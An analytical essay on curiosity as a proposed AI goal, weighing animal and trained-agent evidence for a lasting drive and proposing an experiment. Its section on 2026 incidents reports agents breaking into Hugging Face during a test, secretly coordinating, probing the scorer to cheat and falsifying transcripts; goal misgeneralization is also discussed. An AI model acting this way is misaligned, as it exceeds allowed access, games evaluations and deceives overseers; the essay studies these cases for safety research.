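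A defender can reply that people keep producing new art, science and politics. If these were worth more than 10 units a year, the AI in this example would never switch to the accelerator. This is possible, but the AI would also compare people with anything else it could create, and Schmidhuber expects AIs to find one another the most interesting sources of information. The reply also gives the AI no reason to prefer good politics to bad.

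All these rewards encourage an agent to learn, or at least to observe, whereas Musk's argument assumes an AI that wants interesting things to exist. Someone who has finished a detective novel may want the book to survive, but not out of curiosity about the ending. An AI that valued each further year of an interesting civilisation would have a reason to keep people even after it understood them. Its developers would then have to define "interesting". Wars and plagues are also interesting, and excluding them would require the moral judgements that the proposal was meant to avoid.

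### Mistakes about curiosity and mistakes about morality

The proposal could still be the safer choice if mistakes about curiosity did less damage. Musk has in mind the Waluigi effect, named after a video game character who is the opposite of the heroic Luigi. An AI that has learned exactly what is good has also learned what is bad, so a small fault might reverse its goal. Alexander answers that reversing an AI's curiosity would also be dangerous, because an AI that preferred boring things might sterilise Earth and cover it with moon dust.

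Musk's side has the stronger argument on this point. An AI with a reversed morality might try to cause as much suffering as possible, which would be worse than a dead planet. An incurious AI might also just stay inactive in a dark room.

A goal can also be slightly wrong rather than completely reversed. A slightly wrong moral code, such as one that gives too much weight to one culture's customs, will probably still forbid killing and torture, since nearly every version does. Curiosity doesn't include such a rule even in its correct form, so a slightly wrong version wouldn't either. Alexander thinks the goals closest to the good kind of curiosity are unusually bad, and gives vivisection as his example.

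Which mistake is more likely is an empirical question. Alexander doubted in 2023 that reversals were common, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and he had never seen it switch to supporting it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". According to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, this happened when Grok was under instructions not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. So the episode looks more like an unintended effect of an instruction than a reversed morality.

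Yudkowsky and Soares use Grok as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. They report that Musk called Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated" and hoped to fix such problems by training new versions on cleaner data. Grok is a weak test of the proposal, because the instruction concerned political claims and Grok was a chatbot, not a superintelligence rewarded for curiosity. But the case does show that a company can try to build a truth-seeking AI and get something else.

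Better behaviour in training wouldn't show that the AI was safe either. In one of Alexander's examples, developers reward an AI for everything that looks curious, and it finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. But it may have learned to be curious only about things that already exist, and might later ban people from having children because children would make the world more complicated.

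Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could tell it to be as curious as possible and then tell it to stop if it began to vivisect people, but he couldn't take back a built-in goal of maximal curiosity. Developers would also get more practice with obedient AIs, because these are useful for office work long before they are dangerous. But obedience gives power to whoever gives the orders. Alexander hopes that many people would have such AIs and keep one another in check, which is far from certain. He also admits that researchers can't yet make AIs obey reliably.

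Curiosity could still be one goal among several. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable aim for an AI, provided that it isn't the whole plan for safety. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs could learn values as children do, from parents who let them play and explore but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. In this example, curiosity leads the child to burn the ants, and the child stops because the parents have taught it a moral rule.

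## What animals and trained agents show about a lasting drive

Nobody can observe a curiosity drive directly, so researchers have to infer it from an agent's behavior. The best evidence would be an agent that gives something up for information it has learned cannot help with its task. The sacrifice matters because an agent may open a file for no particular reason if it loses nothing by doing so. The agent must also have learned that the information is useless, because an agent that opens a private folder expecting to find a clue is only mistaken about the folder's value.

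To show a lasting drive for information, an agent trained with an exploration bonus would have to keep giving up reward to learn things after the bonus ended. It would also have to do so in settings unlike its training, since an agent that opens useless drawers only in a familiar maze may be repeating actions that once earned reward. And it should lose interest in what it already knows, because an agent that gives up reward to read the same page twice values reading, or perhaps just turning pages, rather than learning something new.

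These criteria are stricter than ordinary usage, which is loose even among specialists. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, complain that their field has no widely agreed view of what counts as curiosity. Wang and Hayden (2020), in *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity*, define curiosity as a desire for information without a strategic motive. This is close to a curiosity drive but leaves out whether the desire lasts.

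### Monkeys that pay for news

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two macaques choose whether to find out early how much water they would get. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later it received a big or a small drink, with equal probability whichever target it chose. One target brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other brought up a symbol that carried no information about the drink. The informative symbol carried 1 bit by Lindley's measure, but it couldn't help the monkey get more water.

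After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 percent of the time and the other almost always. Early notice might have helped them get ready to drink, so the researchers ran a version in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the water, and the choice affected only whether the monkey learned the size of the reward immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys still preferred to know immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too, so they weren't just attached to a colour.

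The monkeys gave up nothing in that experiment, but Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys reliably gave up water to see the result of a gamble early. According to the University of Rochester, they would accept winnings up to 25 percent smaller, such as 75 drops of water instead of 100. Seeing the result early did not make the water arrive sooner. Bussell, Badman and colleagues report that mice also give up water for information that doesn't change their reward.

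This meets the requirement of giving up reward for useless information, but the animals may be doing so for another reason. Suppose the big drink counts as 1 and the small one as 0, and the monkey's pleasure at seeing a symbol equals the square of the drink it expects. The informative symbols are then worth 1 or 0, an average of 0.5. The meaningless symbol, which leaves the monkey expecting half a drink, is worth 0.5² = 0.25. Such a monkey would choose the informative colour because it enjoys good news more than it minds bad news. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that their experiment can't exclude this kind of explanation. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers another explanation, a model in which animals savour a reward they know is coming. The model reproduces similar choices by macaques.

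The monkeys in the gambling experiment were more eager for information when more water was at stake. A desire for information alone wouldn't produce this, because learning the outcome of an even gamble resolves 1 bit of uncertainty whether the prize is 10 drops or 100. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, conclude that monkeys look for cues about rewards both to reduce uncertainty and to see signs that a reward is coming. That seems the most reasonable reading of the animal experiments as a whole. A cleaner test would offer an animal information about a gamble it had turned down, since it would learn nothing about its own reward.

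People also explore for mixed reasons. In the experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, the hope of money explains some, but not all, of the time that participants spent among the 50 random images.

### How far evolution resembles training

Evolution selects for offspring, but it has produced monkeys that give up water for information. One hypothesis, described in *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, is that information helped animals survive so often that its value became hardwired. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) compare people with trained agents. People care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have, and the researchers expect trained agents to learn similar substitutes for the intended goal, particularly ones that are simpler or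 bring more frequent feedback.

The parallel between animals and trained agents is weakest on whether the drive lasts. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 brain cells in monkeys, probably cells that release dopamine, and found that those that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information. These cells belong to a reward system that the animal keeps for life, whereas an artificial agent's bonus normally stops when training ends. The monkeys therefore resemble an agent whose bonus never ends, and their behaviour cannot show what an agent would do once its bonus stopped.

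Training can also correct a useless habit much faster than evolution can, because it adjusts the agent directly, but both need cases where the habit does harm. Advance notice of food is probably useful to a wild monkey most of the time, so its ancestors had little opportunity to evolve to ignore notice they couldn't use. Similarly, a coding agent that trains only on tasks where reading more files helps has little opportunity to learn not to read files it doesn't need.

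### Agents that trained on curiosity first

Researchers often train agents on an intrinsic reward alone and then on a task, so the bonus ends partway through training. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) made this design a standard benchmark. It used each of eight methods, including ICM, RND and disagreement among models, to train simulated robots for up to 2 million steps without a task. It then deleted the stored experience, kept the network's weights and trained each agent for another 100,000 steps on a task such as walking on two legs or reaching for a target with an arm.

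The best methods achieved 40 to 70 percent of the score of an agent that had trained on the task for 2 million steps. Longer training on curiosity made no difference or lowered the later score in 9 of 18 comparisons, although it should have helped. This pattern would appear if the agent was still looking for novelty when it should have been walking, if its network had become harder to retrain, or if its representation of the world no longer suited the task. Laskin and colleagues measured only task reward, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The tasks also never let the robots give up reward to learn something.

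Later agents did much better. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports nearly optimal scores, and notes that the environment hardly changes between the two phases, which makes it easier for an agent to reuse a model of how the environment works. The first phase also helped its agents in a test with visual changes and disturbances. These results show that knowledge gained through curiosity can outlast the curiosity reward, but an agent could keep all that knowledge and have no further interest in learning.

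Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for language models in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They first trained models on their own answers without checking whether the answers were correct, then trained them with ordinary rewards. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 55.6 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for a version that had rewards throughout. But the study is further from a test of curiosity than its title suggests, because the first phase gave every answer the same positive score. This encouraged whatever the model already tended to write and did not reward novelty.

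The central question about a lasting drive is whether an agent keeps giving up reward for useless information after its bonus ends, and none of these three experiments measured this.

### The coin and the keys

Langosco and co-authors provide better evidence that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal, although their agents had no exploration bonus. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

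The coin had always been next to a wall, so the researchers then tested whether the agent had learned to go to the wall or simply to go right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing in front of it. This test is a good model for research on curiosity because it changes the environment so that the agent would behave differently under each explanation.

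Another of their experiments bears more directly on the question of knowledge. An agent in a maze collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the proportions. With ten keys and five chests, for example, five keys would be worthless, but the agent typically collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. This delayed its reward, which reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

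If the keys were facts, this agent would be accepting a small loss to get useless information in a new setting, though it had never been rewarded for information itself. This partly supports intrinsification, in which a means becomes an end. But the agent had never trained in a maze with too many keys, so the experiment doesn't show that its tendency to collect them would persist after corrective training.

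Correction can be easy. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept heading for the cheese's usual corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area during training.

The choice of training examples may therefore matter as much as their number. Suppose an agent's interest in useless facts lowers its score by 5 points in 1 percent of levels and has no effect in the rest. The average loss is 0.05 points, so training for a high average score puts little pressure on the agent to drop the interest. A method that selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score would keep training it on that 1 percent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*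 (2025) found such methods more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though only in simple grid worlds and not in every case.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators judged that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

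The pursuit of task reward explains better than curiosity why these agents wanted to understand how something worked. Many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake. They had found a way to produce the required answer without solving the task, and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. If a pass is worth 10 and an agent has no honest way to get one, a fact about the scorer that gives it a 20 percent chance of cheating successfully is worth 2. Even an agent with no interest in knowledge for its own sake would therefore have reason to look for that fact.

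Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments meant to inform the group. This looks more like giving something up for knowledge. However, some of these agents already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they had little to lose. The information was also meant to help other agents pass, so it was a means to a shared goal.

The agents whose reasoning METR describes recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway, so misreading the scope is a weak explanation for their behaviour. One agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, which shows that at least this agent understood the limits.

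Habits from training are harder to assess. Training that rewards an agent for never giving up could teach it to keep probing for a way through, even when the task is impossible and the next step is forbidden. OpenAI describes one of the models involved as highly persistent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour. The six-day investigation couldn't answer that question because it excluded earlier incidents during training. The habit and task-reward explanations are also compatible, since probing may have become a habit because it used to bring reward.

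A curiosity drive could also have been at work, but the main findings can be explained without one. The evidence for such a drive would be stronger if agents studied systems unrelated to their scores, or kept investigating after they had passed.

The agents' own statements add little evidence of a lasting drive. Some agents expressed great excitement when they discovered the message board, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" But a language model learns from human text how people write when something surprises them, so it can produce the exclamation without any lasting interest in discovery. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The stated reasons fit what the agents did, so they are some evidence, but they can't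 establish what the agents would want in other circumstances.

The UK AI Security Institute also reported in 2026 that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in test runs. The possibility that the agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do deserves more weight here, because an agent in a test may reasonably assume that everything within reach is part of the exercise. It may also expect the action to help with its task, or have learned the action in training. A count of unsanctioned actions doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It would be evidence of a curiosity drive only if the agents had sought information they knew was useless to them.

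### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could train three copies of a language model to fix bugs. The first would receive only the task reward. The second would also receive a bonus for new information, and the third would instead receive a fixed bonus for opening any folder, including folders it had already read. The researchers would then end both bonuses, stop all training and test the three copies alongside the original model. They would need the original for comparison because it may already have learned to act curious from human text.

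In the test, opening a folder would cost the agent part of its score. Some folders would have no bearing on the bug, and the agent would know this from a reliable description. The researchers would also erase its memory after each task, so that it couldn't expect to use the contents later. The explanations then predict different choices:

| Explanation | Opens a new, useless folder? | Opens one it has already read? | Opens a new one in an unfamiliar setting? | Still opens new ones when told this isn't part of the job? |
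|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | No | No | No | No |
| Misread scope | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Habit of opening folders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Curiosity drive | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The unfamiliar setting should share as little as possible with the training tasks. It might be a text adventure where the agent can pay to look inside sealed rooms. Researchers could also reuse the colour swap from the monkey experiment. If blue folders had always contained something new and red ones nothing, they could reverse the colours, tell the agent, and see whether it switched to red folders for the information or kept choosing blue.

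A very general habit of opening anything new could still look like a drive. To tell the two apart, the researchers could put the useless information behind several steps that training had never rewarded, such as finding a password in one place and paying to use it in another. Habit would not easily explain an agent that planned this route, paid for each step and stopped once it had read the contents.

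The most informative measurement is the largest number of points each copy will give up to open a useless folder. If the copy with the information bonus would give up 0.5 points and the copy without it only 0.1, the bonus has left a difference of 0.4. The deduction for opening a folder has to start close to zero, because an agent that still values new folders at 0.94 points will seem to have lost the drive completely if every deduction is 1 point. Repeating the test at intervals during further training on the task alone, with some useless folders included, would show whether the difference disappears and how many useless folders the agent has to open before it does.
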